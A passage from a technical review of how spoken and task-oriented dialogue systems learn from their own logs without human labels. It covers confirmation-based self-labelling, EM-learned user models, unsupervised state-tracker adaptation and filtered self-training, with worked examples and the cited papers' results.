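|---|---|---|
| All turns, human labels | 0.1200 | 0.0989 |
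| A random sample the size of the self-labelled set, human labels | 0.1239 | 0.1097 |
| The self-labelled turns, human labels | 0.1321 | 0.1088 |
| The self-labelled turns, the system's labels | 0.1443 | 0.1293 |
| The self-labelled turns, human labels with random errors added | 0.1475 | 0.1245 |
| No information about individual turns | 0.2156 | 0.1574 |

For Let's Go, training on a random third of the turns instead of all of them worsened performance by 0.0039. Replacing that random third with the turns the rule could label worsened it by another 0.0082, because of selection bias. Replacing the human labels on those turns with the system's own worsened it by a further 0.0122. Wrong labels therefore caused about half of the total drop in performance, selection bias about a third, and the smaller number of labels about a sixth.

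The model with random errors was trained on labels as accurate as the system's, but with the errors on randomly chosen turns, to test whether the system's own mistakes were especially harmful. It scored slightly worse than the self-labelled model, but the difference was not statistically significant. So the system's labelling errors did no more damage on Let's Go than the same number of random ones.

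Bohus and Rudnicky point out that a system can collect more labels at no cost to its developers. More labels would help least with Let's Go, where the self-labelled model appeared to have stopped improving as the dataset grew. A larger log would remove only the loss from having too few labels, which was already the smallest of the three losses.

### RoomLine's weaker result

On RoomLine, self-labelling closed 48% of the gap, and rescaling with 100 human labels did not significantly improve on that. Bohus and Rudnicky expected a weaker result because RoomLine asked for fewer explicit confirmations and so collected less than half as many labels. RoomLine's model was still improving when the data ran out, which supports this explanation.

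But the largest loss came from wrong labels, which accounted for 0.0205 of the 0.0304 gap between self-labelling and full supervision. This was surprising because RoomLine's labels were more accurate than those of Let's Go. Bohus and Rudnicky suggest that errors matter more when labels are few or when one class is much rarer than the other.

If each system labelled 1,000 typical turns and its labelling errors fell at random, RoomLine would correctly label about 170 turns as misunderstood and wrongly give the same label to about 82 good ones. For Let's Go, the figures would be 255 and 121. In both cases, about a third of the "misunderstood" labels would be wrong. Because misunderstood turns are rarer in RoomLine, its higher overall accuracy would give it no advantage on the class that a confidence model most needs to recognise.

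Selection bias did no measurable harm in RoomLine, even though the system confirmed mainly low-confidence turns. Its random confirmations may have helped by adding some high-confidence turns to the labelled set, but the experiments do not isolate their effect.

A developer who could borrow from a similar system would have done better to use that system's confidence model. The Let's Go prototype's model closed 73% of the gap on RoomLine without any adjustment.

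### What happens when the system asks fewer questions?

All these results come from a single batch of training on recorded calls. Bohus and Rudnicky proposed, but did not test, a continuing loop. A new system would begin by confirming everything and retrain its confidence model as users answered. As the model improved, the system would rely on it more and eventually ask for confirmation only when confidence was very low.

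Retraining in this loop would affect the labels mainly by changing which turns receive one. Suppose the system no longer confirms everything when a new stop opens, and the recogniser transcribes the stop's name as "Liberty and Wood". If the confidence model gives this result 95%, the system accepts it without asking. Callers hear the wrong bus times, and the log lacks a "no" answer for the model to learn from.

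The opposite error, too little confidence in a correct result, tends to correct itself: the system asks the caller to confirm, the caller says "yes", and the model's confidence rises. But the system gets no labels where the model is confident but wrong, so a mistake can persist even if the rule never produces a false label.

Keeping the labels from the early period, when the system confirmed everything, offers some protection. That protection weakens as conditions change, which Bohus and Rudnicky expect to happen as developers alter the system and users gain experience.

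The confidence model can also affect how the system recognises a user's answer. Both systems ran two recognisers in parallel, one trained on male voices and one on female voices, and kept whichever result had the higher confidence. Retraining the model could therefore change whether an indistinct reply counts as a yes or a no, even though the model would have had no labelled replies to learn from.

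A partial remedy is to keep confirming some confident turns at random, as RoomLine did during data collection. If its three random actions were equally likely, it explicitly confirmed about one in 15 of the turns it would otherwise have accepted. For 1,000 such turns with an error rate of 5%, it would ask about 67 questions. Three or four of these would uncover mistakes, and the system would recognise a "no" for about two of them. Callers would also have answered more than 60 unnecessary questions. Bohus and Rudnicky note that a question adds a turn to the current call but may improve later ones, and they leave resolving this conflict to future work.

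They also suggest that a system could gather labels without extra questions, for instance by treating every turn in a smoothly progressing dialogue as understood. Bohus's counts make this look risky. When RoomLine repeated a wrong value in an implicit confirmation, users did not try to correct it in 118 of 229 cases. Labels based on the lack of a correction would have marked all 118 mistakes as correct. Their other suggestion is safer. If a user corrects a value later in the call, the system labels the turn it took that value from as misunderstood.

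### Estimating accuracy for each caller

Komatani and Rudnicky used yes and no answers to estimate how well the Kyoto system recognised each caller. Their formula is

estimated accuracy = (2 × affirmatives + negatives) / all turns

When a user answers "yes", the study assumes that the system has correctly recognised both the "yes" and the turn it confirms, so it counts two correct turns. It counts a "no" as one correct turn, the "no" itself. It counts all other turns as errors, because many callers repeat themselves instead of saying "no".

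Applied to all 27,519 turns in the log at once, the formula gives 75.9%, close to the 72.6% calculated from human transcripts. The running estimates for individual callers also followed their true accuracy fairly well, with a correlation of 0.81.

The estimate was less useful for spotting particular errors. Komatani and Rudnicky tried to predict whether the system had misinterpreted a barge-in, which is a turn that the caller begins while the system is still speaking. Predictions based only on the caller's barge-in rate were 71.8% accurate. Adding the estimated recognition accuracy raised this to 74.3%, while adding the accuracy measured from transcripts instead raised it to 78.6%. The automatic estimate therefore gave a little over a third of the improvement that transcripts gave. Komatani and Okuno developed the approach further in *Online Error Detection of Barge-In Utterances by Using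 Individual Users' Utterance Histories* to detect errors during a call.

### Trusting what matches the final goal

A system can also wait until the end of a conversation to decide which of its earlier recognition results to trust. Sudoh and Nakano (2005) did this in *Post-dialogue confidence scoring for unsupervised statistical language model training*. According to Komatani and Rudnicky's summary, they counted a recognition result as correct if it matched the user's intention when the dialogue was complete. If the airport caller ended up with bus times from the airport, the system would trust an earlier result of "the airport" and distrust "Liberty and Wood". The trusted words, unlike a bare "no", can then be used to train the recogniser's language model, which estimates which words are likely to occur together.

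*Using untranscribed user utterances for improving language models based on confidence scoring* (Nakano and Hazen, 2003) describes an earlier method that selected results by recognition confidence alone and could send the least confident ones to human transcribers first. Waiting until the end of the dialogue lets the system also use the caller's later corrections. But the final goal is still the system's own interpretation, so if the caller gives up before correcting "Liberty and Wood", the end of the log may appear to support the mistake.

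In *音声対話システムのための統計的言語理解モデルの構成とその学習*, Sudoh and Nakano extended the method to language understanding as a repeated self-training loop. Developers build the confidence measure once from a small set of transcribed dialogues, then keep its parameters fixed. But the meaning attached to each selected sentence comes from the understanding module being retrained. A sentence that the system recognized correctly but misinterpreted could therefore pass the confidence check and reinforce the misinterpretation.

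Sudoh and Nakano tested one round of self-training on 1,474 dialogues between 150 people and an experimental bus timetable system, whose speech recogniser got about 65% of words right. They started with about 700 human-labelled turns and added examples selected from about 9,000 unlabelled ones, giving each human-labelled turn 15 times the weight of a self-labelled one. Errors in the extracted meaning fell slightly overall, but the improvement was very small in two of the four test splits. They concluded that they still had to find a way to make the gains consistent.

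## Inferring the hidden dialogue state: user models learned without annotation

A rule that turns a caller's "no" into a label must mark each turn as right or wrong. Another approach treats what the caller wanted and what the caller really said as hidden variables, and fits a model to all their possible values, weighted by probability. If the system assigns a 50% probability to the caller wanting "Australian" and 30% to "Austrian", the call counts as half a request for the first and three-tenths of a request for the second.

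The result is a user model, which consists of probabilities for what users want, how often they change their minds and what they say in a given situation. A state tracker needs these probabilities to interpret each new turn, and developers can also use them to simulate callers.

### Expectation maximisation on a hundred calls

Suppose every caller wants either Austrian or Australian food, and the recogniser outputs the right word 80% of the time, whichever one the caller says. In a log of 100 calls, it output "Austrian" 38 times and "Australian" 62 times. The developer wants to know what share of callers really wanted Austrian food.

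Expectation maximisation, or EM, starts from a guess, say 50%, and alternates between two steps. The expectation step works out a belief for each call. With a starting guess of 50%, a caller heard as "Austrian" wanted Austrian food with probability 0.8, and a caller heard as "Australian" wanted it with probability 0.2. The expected number of Austrian requests is therefore

38 × 0.8 + 62 × 0.2 = 42.8

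The maximisation step uses this expected count as if it were real and changes the guess to 42.8%. Further rounds give 38.3% and 35.4%, and the estimate settles at 30%. This fits the log exactly, because if 30 callers wanted Austrian food, the recogniser would hear 24 of them correctly and mishear 14 of the other 70 as asking for it, which makes 38.

A system that gives each call a hard label, based on its top belief, counts 38 Austrian requests in the first round and in every later one, so more rounds would not improve its estimate.

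EM can learn from its own soft labels because they combine the model's guess with the recogniser's output. A model that trains on its own full probabilities alone normally learns nothing from them. If the estimate is 50%, the model predicts 50 "Austrian" results in 100 calls, but the log has only 38. EM adjusts the estimate until the prediction matches the log. The recogniser's mistakes show up in these totals even though they can't be identified from any single call.

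This works only if the assumed 80% accuracy is right. Suppose that half the callers want Austrian food, but the recogniser turns 60% of their requests into "Australian" and never makes the opposite mistake. Then 20% of the results in the log are "Austrian". With 80% accuracy in both directions, the log would contain the same share if nobody wanted Austrian food, so the model's estimate falls towards zero. Counting the recogniser's results directly would have given 20%, which is also wrong but closer to the true 50%.

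### A telephone directory with a fixed goal

*Using Automatically Transcribed Dialogs to Learn User Models in a Spoken Dialog System* (Syed and Williams, 2008) applied EM to a voice-controlled telephone directory at a large company. In one example, a caller asks for John Doe, the recogniser produces "Jane Roe", and the system asks whether to ring Jane Roe's office or cell phone. The caller says, "No, no, John Doe", but the recogniser picks up only "no", so the right name never appears in the automatic transcript. Because callers say "no" far more often when the system has the wrong name, EM can still assign most of the probability to a recognition error in the first turn.

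Syed and Williams's user model gives the probability of each of 13 user actions after each of 14 system actions. These probabilities also depend on whether the system has the right name, whether it has the right type of phone, and whether the caller has mentioned a location. That makes 1,344 free parameters. To keep the number this low, they assumed that a caller wants to reach the same person throughout the call, which let them replace all the names in the directory with generic placeholders.

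They estimated the recogniser's error rate by transcribing 50 dialogues by hand and counting the errors, rather than learning it from the log. They assumed that each error replaces the user's action with another chosen at random. The method therefore needs some human work, but a more complex user model would not need more.

Syed and Williams then trained three user models on 315 real dialogues and tested them on another 146. They scored each model by its log-likelihood, which is higher when the model assigns more probability to what users did. A model trained on human transcripts scored −3.73, and one that treated the automatic transcripts as correct scored −5.80. The model trained with EM scored −4.33, closing 71% of the gap between the other two.

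EM usually stops at a local maximum, a solution that no small change can improve but that may not be the best, so the result can depend on the starting guess. Syed and Williams ran it from 50 random starting points, and every run beat the face-value model. On simulated calls, EM closed only about half the gap, and it needed a fair number of dialogues to do so because it had to estimate eight times as many parameters as the face-value model.

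Syed and Williams suggested that a system could use the method to keep learning about its users while in use. But they tested it only on a fixed log, which the updated model could not influence.

### Letting the goal change

People looking for a restaurant do change their minds, often because the system has just told them that there is nothing suitable. Thomson and Young (2010), in *Bayesian update of dialogue state*, described a tracker that allows for this. It splits the hidden state into the user's goal, the user's true act (the meaning of what they said in that turn) and a short history of the dialogue. Thomson, Jurčíček and colleagues (2010), in *Parameter Learning for POMDP Spoken Dialogue Models*, showed how to learn the tracker's probabilities without annotation. Leaving out the history, their model of one turn is

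P(*g′*, *u*, *o* | *g*, *a*) = P(*g′* | *g*, *a*) × P(*u* | *g′*, *a*) × P(*o* | *u*)

where *g* and *g′* are the user's goal before and after the turn changes, *a* is the system's last action, *u* is the user's true act, and *o* is the list of scored hypotheses that the system receives.

The first factor is the probability that the goal stays the same or changes. For most slots, all values share a single probability of change, so evidence that callers seldom switch from Thai to Greek food also applies to Austrian. This probability can depend on the situation, such as whether the system has just said that no venue has the requested value. The second factor describes how users express their goals. Hand-written rules determine whether an act contradicts a goal, and the model learns how often such contradictions occur, which should be rare. The last factor comes from the hypotheses' confidence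 scores, which the method takes as given.

Each set of probabilities has a Dirichlet prior, which works like a stock of imaginary observations and keeps a few odd calls from moving the estimate far. Suppose a developer starts with nine imaginary turns in which the goal stayed the same and one in which it changed, then observes three changes in ten real turns. The estimated chance of a change is 4 in 20, or 20%, instead of the 30% that the real turns alone would give.

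In practice the changes are hidden as well, and exact calculation is too slow, so Thomson and colleagues used expectation propagation, which replaces each factor with a simpler approximation. The algorithm removes one factor's approximation, combines the true factor with the approximations of the others, and finds the simple distribution closest to the result. It repeats this for each factor until the approximations stop changing. Expectation propagation produces a distribution for each parameter, whereas the EM of Syed and Williams produces a single best value. The estimate of a probability therefore stays uncertain when the log contains little evidence about it.

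### Learning from noisy hypotheses and from true acts

Thomson and colleagues tested the method on TownInfo, a system that gives tourist information about an invented town. They trained one user model on the system's own noisy hypotheses and another on the users' true acts. They then used each model to rescore the hypotheses in new dialogues, using evidence from the whole conversation. For example, a caller who clearly asked for a hotel in one turn probably did not ask for a bar in the next.

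They ran this test once on simulated dialogues, with 1,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, and once on conversations with people. In the second test, the models learned from the 720 dialogues in a collection called MAR09 and rescored 648 dialogues from another, FEB08. Each collection came from several dialogue systems. The table shows how often the top hypothesis was right. It also gives the normalised cross-entropy of the confidence scores, which is 1 for perfect scores and 0 for scores no more informative than the overall average.

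| | Simulated: accuracy | Simulated: confidence | Human: accuracy | Human: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rescoring | 75.7% | 0.586 | 73.3% | −0.033 |
| Model learned from noisy hypotheses | 81.7% | 0.650 | 73.4% | 0.327 |
| Model learned from true acts | 81.5% | 0.632 | 73.9% | 0.338 |

In the simulation, learning from the system's own errors did not reduce accuracy. The noisy model scored 0.2 points higher, but that is about 29 of 14,358 utterances and is best read as a tie. The right answer was somewhere in the list for 93.5% of utterances, which set the upper limit for rescoring, and both models achieved about a third of the possible gain.

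However, the simulator's errors had two convenient properties that a real recogniser's errors may not have. A hypothesis with a confidence score of 0.6 was right 60% of the time, and an error in one turn did not make another more likely in the next. This was because the simulator drew a new set of scores for each turn and used them as the probabilities of placing the true act at each position in the list.

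With human callers, accuracy barely changed. Even the model trained on true acts gained only about half a point, although the right act was in the list for 79.2% of utterances, which left room for a gain of nearly six points. Thomson and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of confusion that real recognisers make.

The confidence scores improved much more. The original scores, at −0.033, were slightly worse than no information, and the model learned from noisy hypotheses improved them almost as much as the model learned from true acts did. A system that uses confidence to decide when to ask a caller for confirmation would benefit even if its top guesses stayed the same.

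Thomson and colleagues also trained a dialogue policy with a learned user model, and it outperformed a policy trained with hand-set parameters at every simulated error rate. But they had fitted the user model to the true acts in 1,000 simulated dialogues. The experiment is therefore evidence for learned parameters over hand-set ones, but it doesn't show how well a policy performs when its user model is learned from recognition output that contains errors.

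Lee and Eskenazi (2012), in *POMDP-Based Let's Go System for Spoken Dialog Challenge*, came closer to a test of that kind. They replaced the dialogue manager of a Let's Go system, kept every other component, and used unsupervised methods to learn all the models the new manager required. Such a manager typically needs a simulated caller for training and an estimate of the speech recogniser's reliability. In the 2011 Spoken Dialog Challenge, their system performed about as well as the base system, which its developers had improved since the previous year's challenge. The new manager also tracked beliefs and chose its actions differently, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of learning without labels. It does show that the process can produce a usable system with little human labour.

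### When errors average out

When users repeat themselves, a recogniser's error rate can be estimated without human labels. Suppose each caller in the earlier example names the same cuisine twice, and the recogniser mishears each mention independently 20% of the time. Its two results will then disagree in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%, of calls. A developer who sees 32% disagreement can calculate the error rate from it without listening to any calls. EM does the equivalent when it fits the error rate along with the share of Austrian requests.

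The calculation has a second solution, since an error rate of 80% also gives 32% disagreement. A model in which 30% of callers want Austrian food and the recogniser is usually right predicts exactly the same log as one in which 70% want it and the recogniser is usually wrong. More calls won't distinguish these models, but a sensible starting guess, a prior, or a small transcribed sample like the one Syed and Williams used will.

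Systematic recognition errors are more dangerous because they remove the disagreement between results. If the recogniser always transcribes "Austrian" as "Australian" for callers with a certain accent, the two results match, and the model infers that the recogniser is reliable and the caller wants Australian food. Other evidence may still expose the error, such as callers often saying "no" when offered the Australian grill, but the model can use those replies only if it links refusals to the user's goal.

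Overconfident scores cause similar damage. If the recogniser twice scores "Australian" at 0.9 and "Austrian" at 0.1, a tracker that starts with even odds and treats the two results as independent reaches a belief in "Australian" of 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%. If the same misheard vowel produced both scores, the second result should have left the belief near 90%.

A wrong assumption about users can also make good evidence look like noise. If a caller asks for the north of town and later for the south, a model that assumes a fixed goal must treat one of the requests as misheard. The more flexible model of Thomson and colleagues can treat the second request as a change of mind. However, a model that assigns a high probability to changes of mind may treat a correction as a new goal and leave the earlier mistake in place.

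Discriminative trackers predict the goal directly from features of the conversation. Because they don't model how a goal produces words, they avoid some of these assumptions. But they also lose the check that kept the estimate from going wrong in the first example, where the model had to predict how often the recogniser would produce each word.

### A language model fills in the hidden state

In *Unsupervised End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue with LLMs*, King and Flanigan (2024) brought this check to language models. They started with unlabelled conversations and a schema, which lists the functions a booking system offers and the information each one needs. For every turn, a language model inferred what the user asked for and what the agent's reply was meant to do, such as requesting a price range or offering a hotel.

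The conversations came from MultiWOZ, a collection of more than 10,000 dialogues in which people played both the user and the system. The log therefore contains replies from reasonably competent human agents, which are strong outside evidence of what the users wanted. A deployed system's own log would contain replies based on its misunderstandings.

To label an utterance, the model first proposes several candidates. It then reverses the question and scores each candidate by how probable the utterance would be if that label were true. This is known as a noisy-channel model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives the reply "What about All Saints Church?" a 50% chance of being a request for information and a 30% chance of being an offer. Requests are common, so they are a safe guess for almost any reply. But these exact words might make up one in a million requests and one in ten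 thousand offers, so the reversed question favours the offer. (For user requests, King and Flanigan multiply the two probabilities; for the agent's replies, they found the reversed one alone to work best.)

Next, they train a smaller model on the chosen labels, use it to relabel all the conversations, and retrain. They call this hard EM because each turn keeps only its best label. The method therefore lacks the partial counts of Syed and Williams, which gave some protection against lock-in.

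Even so, the resulting system completed 68.3% of test dialogues successfully, against 26.7% for GPT-3.5, a much larger model that received the same schema but no training dialogues. It also beat the same design trained on MultiWOZ's human labels, which reached 61.7%. That gap reflects the design more than any weakness in human labels, since the best supervised system in the comparison reached 84.2%. The inferred labels captured the user's whole request correctly in only 39.7% of turns.

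King and Flanigan also ran a greedy version that skipped the reversed question and kept the model's first choice. Hard EM improved this version too, but after two rounds it was 33 points behind the full system on a score that combines task success with the wording of replies. In a sample of ten dialogues in which at least one version failed, the greedy system chose an inappropriate action in eight, and the full system in none. When one user asked for parks on the south side of town, the greedy system chose to ask which area the user wanted, then replied that there were no parks there. Both versions choose actions the same way during a conversation, so the labels they learned from probably explain the difference. King and Flanigan suspect that the greedy system overuses common actions such as requests. The full system also overuses them compared with human agents, but less than the greedy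 system does.

One relabelling was enough, and they plotted no more than two rounds, so we can't tell from the experiment whether that tendency would grow over ten. They also checked whether the language model had memorised the answers. They searched its training data and found 42 labelled turns for each of the two labelling tasks, under 0.06% of MultiWOZ. Half of the labels for the agent's replies were wrong. Adding the leaked examples to the prompt slightly lowered the untrained system's score.

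A system may not need the intermediate labels at all. *Evaluating and Enhancing Out-of-Domain Generalization of Task-Oriented Dialog Systems for Task Completion* (2025) compared language models trained with and without turn-level annotations. Those trained without them had only the dialogue history as context, yet were consistently better at completing tasks, which required a correct call to the booking system. Training without annotations removes one source of wrong labels, but it also removes the explicit record of what the system took the user to want, which a developer would need to trace a failed booking back to a misheard word.

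## Training a state tracker on its own later guesses

A state tracker can often estimate a caller's goal more accurately one turn after the caller first states it. *Robust Dialog State Tracking Using Delexicalised Recurrent Neural Networks and Unsupervised Adaptation* (Henderson, Thomson and Young, 2014) uses these later estimates to adapt a tracker to new kinds of request without human labels. The hidden-variable methods inferred a goal by modelling how goals produce words. Henderson and colleagues instead train the tracker's belief at one turn to resemble the belief an unchanged copy of the tracker produces at the next.

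### A tracker that has never heard of pizza

The tracker is a recurrent neural network, which reads a conversation turn by turn and carries a memory forward. Henderson, Thomson and Young's *Word-Based Dialog State Tracking with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2014) describes the original version, which works directly from the recogniser's scored hypotheses without a separate understanding module. Each slot has its own network. At every turn, the network takes in the new words, the system's last action and its own previous belief, and outputs a probability for each value of the slot and for "not mentioned yet".

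The adapted version also reads a copy of each turn in which generic symbols replace the names of slots and values, so that it can cover slots that have no training data. In this copy, "Jamaican food" looks much like "Girton area", because each is a value followed by the name of its slot. A tracker trained on areas can therefore track cuisines as soon as a developer gives it a list of them. But the list does not cover a caller who asks for pizza instead of naming a cuisine.

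### The loss, term by term

For one dialogue, the adapted tracker minimises

sum over *t* of H(*pₜ*) × CE(*qₜ*, *pₜ₊₁*) + λ × ‖*W* − *W*₀‖

where *pₜ* is the initial tracker's belief at turn *t*, *qₜ* is the adapted tracker's belief at the same turn, and *W*₀ and *W* are their parameters. CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the adapted belief agrees with what the initial tracker believed one turn later. H is the entropy of the initial belief, so a turn has a large weight if the initial tracker was unsure about it. The last term is a penalty for moving away from the initial parameters, and λ sets its strength.

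Henderson and colleagues illustrate the loss with a caller who first asks for Chinese food and learns that there is none. The caller then asks, "Any serving pizza?" The system doesn't understand and asks again, and the caller says, "Um, Italian food." With invented probabilities for three cuisines, the initial tracker's beliefs might be:

| Turn | Caller | Chinese | Italian | Indian | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
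| 1 | "Chinese food" | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 2 | "Any serving pizza?" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.09 |
| 3 | "Um, Italian food" | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

With the usual form of cross-entropy, the push on an answer's score is the weight times the gap between its current probability and its target. At turn 2 the target for Italian is 0.96, so the upward push is 1.09 × 0.66, or 0.72. At turn 1 the target is the muddled belief of turn 2, which pulls Chinese down from 0.96 towards 0.40. That target is wrong, since the caller did want Chinese food at that point, but the small weight reduces the push to 0.11.

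The paper's equation gives the entropy the index *t*, but one sentence of the explanation uses *t* + 1. That would swap the two weights, and the tracker would unlearn "Chinese food" much faster than it learnt anything from the second turn. The paper's example works only with *t*.

### When the later turn is confidently wrong

Suppose the recogniser mistakes "Italian" for "Indian" in turn 3, and the tracker gives Indian food 0.96. The weight at turn 2 is still 1.09, because it depends only on how unsure the tracker was at turn 2. Training now pushes Indian up by 0.72, the same amount as it pushed Italian before, because the loss does not measure whether the later belief is reliable.

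The caller may well object, and by turn 4 the tracker may put Italian at 0.96. Each turn is trained only on the one after it, so this correction affects turn 3 but not turn 2. At turn 3 the tracker was confident and the weight is 0.20, so the push away from Indian is only 0.18. A single mishearing would matter little among many calls in which "pizza" comes before "Italian", but a recogniser that regularly confuses the two cuisines would repeatedly train the tracker on the same error.

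The network's design limits what it can learn from either version of the call. As the paper describes it, the network treats all values alike until someone mentions one, so after "Any serving pizza?" it must give Italian and Indian the same score, however long it trains. It can learn that "serving" tends to introduce a new choice of food and that the old choice should lose probability. The tracker in the earlier paper also had a component with separate weights for each value, which could fit unusual phrasings and particular recogniser confusions. That component could have learnt that pizza suggests Italian food or, from bad labels, Indian food.

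### A detail that could make the tracker overconfident

Cross-entropy is not symmetrical, and the paper prints it with the adapted belief outside the logarithm:

CE(*q*, *p*) = −sum over *i* of *qᵢ* log *pᵢ*

As printed, the formula gives the lowest loss when the adapted tracker puts all its probability on the later belief's top value. If the later belief gives Italian 0.96, matching that belief gives a loss of 0.20, while complete certainty about Italian gives 0.04. According to the accompanying text, the loss is lowest when the adapted belief equals the later one, which would be true if *p* and *q* were swapped, as in ordinary classifier training.

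The difference matters most at turns where the caller says nothing about the slot and the belief carries over unchanged. The usual form then leaves the tracker as it is, because the tracker already fits the soft label, while the printed form pushes its belief toward a hard label. It is unclear from the paper which form the program used.

### Adapting in batches

The tracker adapts while it works through a stream of dialogues:

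1. Copy the initial parameters into the adapted tracker and start an empty batch.
2. Track the next dialogue with the adapted tracker, then add it to the batch. Repeat until the batch holds *N* dialogues.
3. Lower the loss over the batch by gradient descent, empty the batch and return to step 2.

The adapted tracker learns from each dialogue only after it has finished tracking it, so its test scores don't benefit from hindsight. The initial tracker provides the labels for every batch. Henderson and colleagues don't report their values of *N* or λ.

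### Gains on the old slots

Their first test used the restaurant dialogues of the second tracking competition. They trained six trackers with labels for area and price range only, then had them track food, a slot with 91 values. Adaptation raised the accuracy of all six, by 1.4 percentage points on average and 3.0 at most. The combined trackers performed about as well as the competition's strongest baseline, which used an understanding module for food.

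The second test was closer to the method's purpose. The training data covered only restaurants, while the test data added pubs and coffee shops and four new slots: what the venue is near, and whether it has television, offers internet access and allows children. The table gives the accuracy for each group of slots and the share of turns in which the tracker got the whole goal right.

| | New slots | Old slots | Whole goal |
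|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six trackers, unadapted | 86.6% | 87.7% | 55.2% |
| Average of six trackers, adapted | 86.9% | 89.0% | 56.6% |
| Six trackers combined, unadapted | 89.3% | 90.0% | 61.6% |
| Six trackers combined, adapted | 89.2% | 90.0% | 62.3% |

The average tracker improved on the old slots but hardly at all on the new ones. The training loss may partly explain the difference. Three of the new slots have only two values, so even with "not mentioned" as a third option, their entropy can't exceed 1.1. The food slot has 28 values in this test, and its entropy can reach 3.4. The same penalty would therefore restrain learning about television far more than learning about food. Henderson and colleagues do not test this explanation.

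Averaging the beliefs of six trackers raised whole-goal accuracy by 6.4 points without any new data. After averaging, adaptation added only 0.7 points, and it raised the squared error of the combined beliefs from 0.565 to 0.587, where 0 is a fully confident right answer and 2 a fully confident wrong one. Higher error despite better accuracy suggests that the tracker became too sure of its remaining mistakes, which hardened labels would cause.

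### Why the errors do not compound

Because the initial tracker never changes, a mistake that the adapted tracker learns from one batch can't affect the labels in the next. If the callers stay the same, the hundredth batch has about the same share of wrong labels as the first. The penalty also limits how closely the adapted tracker can follow the labels.

Freezing the labeller also rules out a degenerate solution. If the adapted tracker supplied its own targets and weights, it could bring the first part of the loss close to zero by assigning nearly all probability to the same cuisine at every turn, whatever the caller said.

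These safeguards apply to a single pass through recorded calls, in which another system had chosen every question. In live use, the adapted tracker's beliefs would guide the conversation. If overconfidence led the system to skip confirmations, the calls would contain fewer corrections, and the frozen tracker could label them less accurately even though its parameters had not changed. A developer might also use the adapted tracker as the initial tracker for another pass. The penalty would then be measured from the new parameters, so ten passes could take the tracker up to ten times as far from its original parameters as one, and mistakes learnt in earlier passes would enter the labels. Henderson and colleagues tested neither situation and left live use to future work.

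Some logs contain stronger evidence than the tracker's later guesses. *Attention Guided Dialogue State Tracking with Sparse Supervision* (2021) considers learning from logged API calls, the structured requests sent to a search or booking service. Commercial systems often log these calls for the dialogue as a whole, so there is only one label at the end, even though the tracker must predict the state at every turn. Such a label provides some outside evidence if a human agent placed the booking or the user approved it, because someone other than the tracker has then endorsed the values. If the system made the call without approval, the label only repeats the tracker's own prediction.

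### Filtering labels when the labeller changes

Later researchers mostly stopped using the frozen labeller and returned to the usual self-training loop, in which the newly trained tracker (the "student") can replace the one that supplied its labels (the "teacher"). Much of their work has gone into filtering the labels the student trains on. They usually test a tracker by hiding 90% of the labels in MultiWOZ and counting the turns at which it gets the whole belief state right, a measure called joint accuracy.

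Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training with Purpose Preserving Augmentation Improves Few-shot Generative Dialogue State Tracking*, ranked labels by the tracker's average confidence in the words it generated and kept the top half. Self-training raised joint accuracy from 41.0% to 42.2%, or to 44.1% when they also trained on reworded sentences. With rewording, keeping every label gave 43.6% and keeping a random half gave 43.1%, so ranking added at most one point. Keeping the top 80% gave 43.1%, which they attribute to wrong labels accepted early. That explanation seems incomplete, because keeping every label did slightly better. Ranking by the single most confident word was worse than ranking at random, because the tracker's confidence in punctuation and slot names is always high.

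In *Tracking Must Go On* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023), the same group replaced the confidence ranking with a verification model, which takes one exchange and its proposed label and classifies the label as true or false. They trained it on the human-labelled dialogues, using the correct labels as positive examples and making negative ones by adding, deleting or replacing a value. This method has no threshold to tune, and the number of accepted labels rises with the teacher's quality.

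The full method raised joint accuracy from 46.6% to 49.8%. Training on all of the teacher's labels, without a filter, gave 48.3%, which is more than half of that gain. Adding generated sentences raised accuracy to 48.5%, and verification added the last 1.3 points. Lee and colleagues describe the result as comparable to training on the full set of labels. It beats several older trackers trained that way, but their own tracker reached 54.5% with all the labels.

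The verified labels were correct more often than the labels selected by any confidence cut-off. But across different cut-offs, label precision was a poor predictor of the student's accuracy, and training on all the labels came close to the best result. Selection bias may have offset the gain in precision.

Self-training also reduced some kinds of mistake more than others. The tracker invented values for slots the user had not mentioned 14% less often, and it overlooked values 10% less often. Cases in which it picked the right slot but the wrong value fell by less than 3%, from 3,219 to 3,131. Confusing "Austrian" with "Australian" is a mistake of this last kind. It would also be hard for a text-based verifier to catch, because the label "Australian" matches a transcript that reads "Australian food". MultiWOZ consists of typed conversations, so these experiments don't test that problem.

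### A second round that made things worse

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *State Value Generation with Prompt Learning and Self-Training*, found that their tracker's most common mistake was leaving out values. When one user accepted a suggested restaurant and asked for a table for five on Friday at 12:30, the tracker listed the day, time and party size but not the restaurant. A student model that trains on many such labels learns to make the same omissions.

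They therefore built a separate estimator that classifies a set of values as correct, incomplete or incorrect, and kept only labels it rated at least 98% likely to be correct. They trained it, like the verifier, on human labels they had deliberately damaged, mostly by removing values. It rated the restaurant example 92% likely to be incomplete. With 10% of the human labels, choosing training examples with the estimator gave 77.7% accuracy per turn, compared with 76.2% when the same number were chosen at random and 75.4% without self-training. With other amounts of labelled data, the estimator's advantage over random choice was 0.4 points or less.

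Gu and colleagues also report the second round of self-training, which many papers leave out:

| Share of dialogues with human labels | Before self-training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66.71% | 67.28% | 66.22% |
| 5% | 74.20% | 76.13% | 75.65% |
| 10% | 75.37% | 77.66% | 77.65% |
| 25% | 78.23% | 78.95% | 78.60% |

The second round of self-training never improved the tracker. With 1% of the labels, or 84 dialogues, it left the tracker slightly worse than before any self-training. In that setting, the estimator accepted 30,852 new turns in the first round and only 5,963 in the second, and Gu and colleagues found more errors among the later ones. The first round had used most of the easy turns, so the second drew largely on turns the estimator had previously rejected. The declines are small, and two rounds are too few to tell whether they would continue,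 but the filter did not prevent them.

### Correcting human labels, and when to do it

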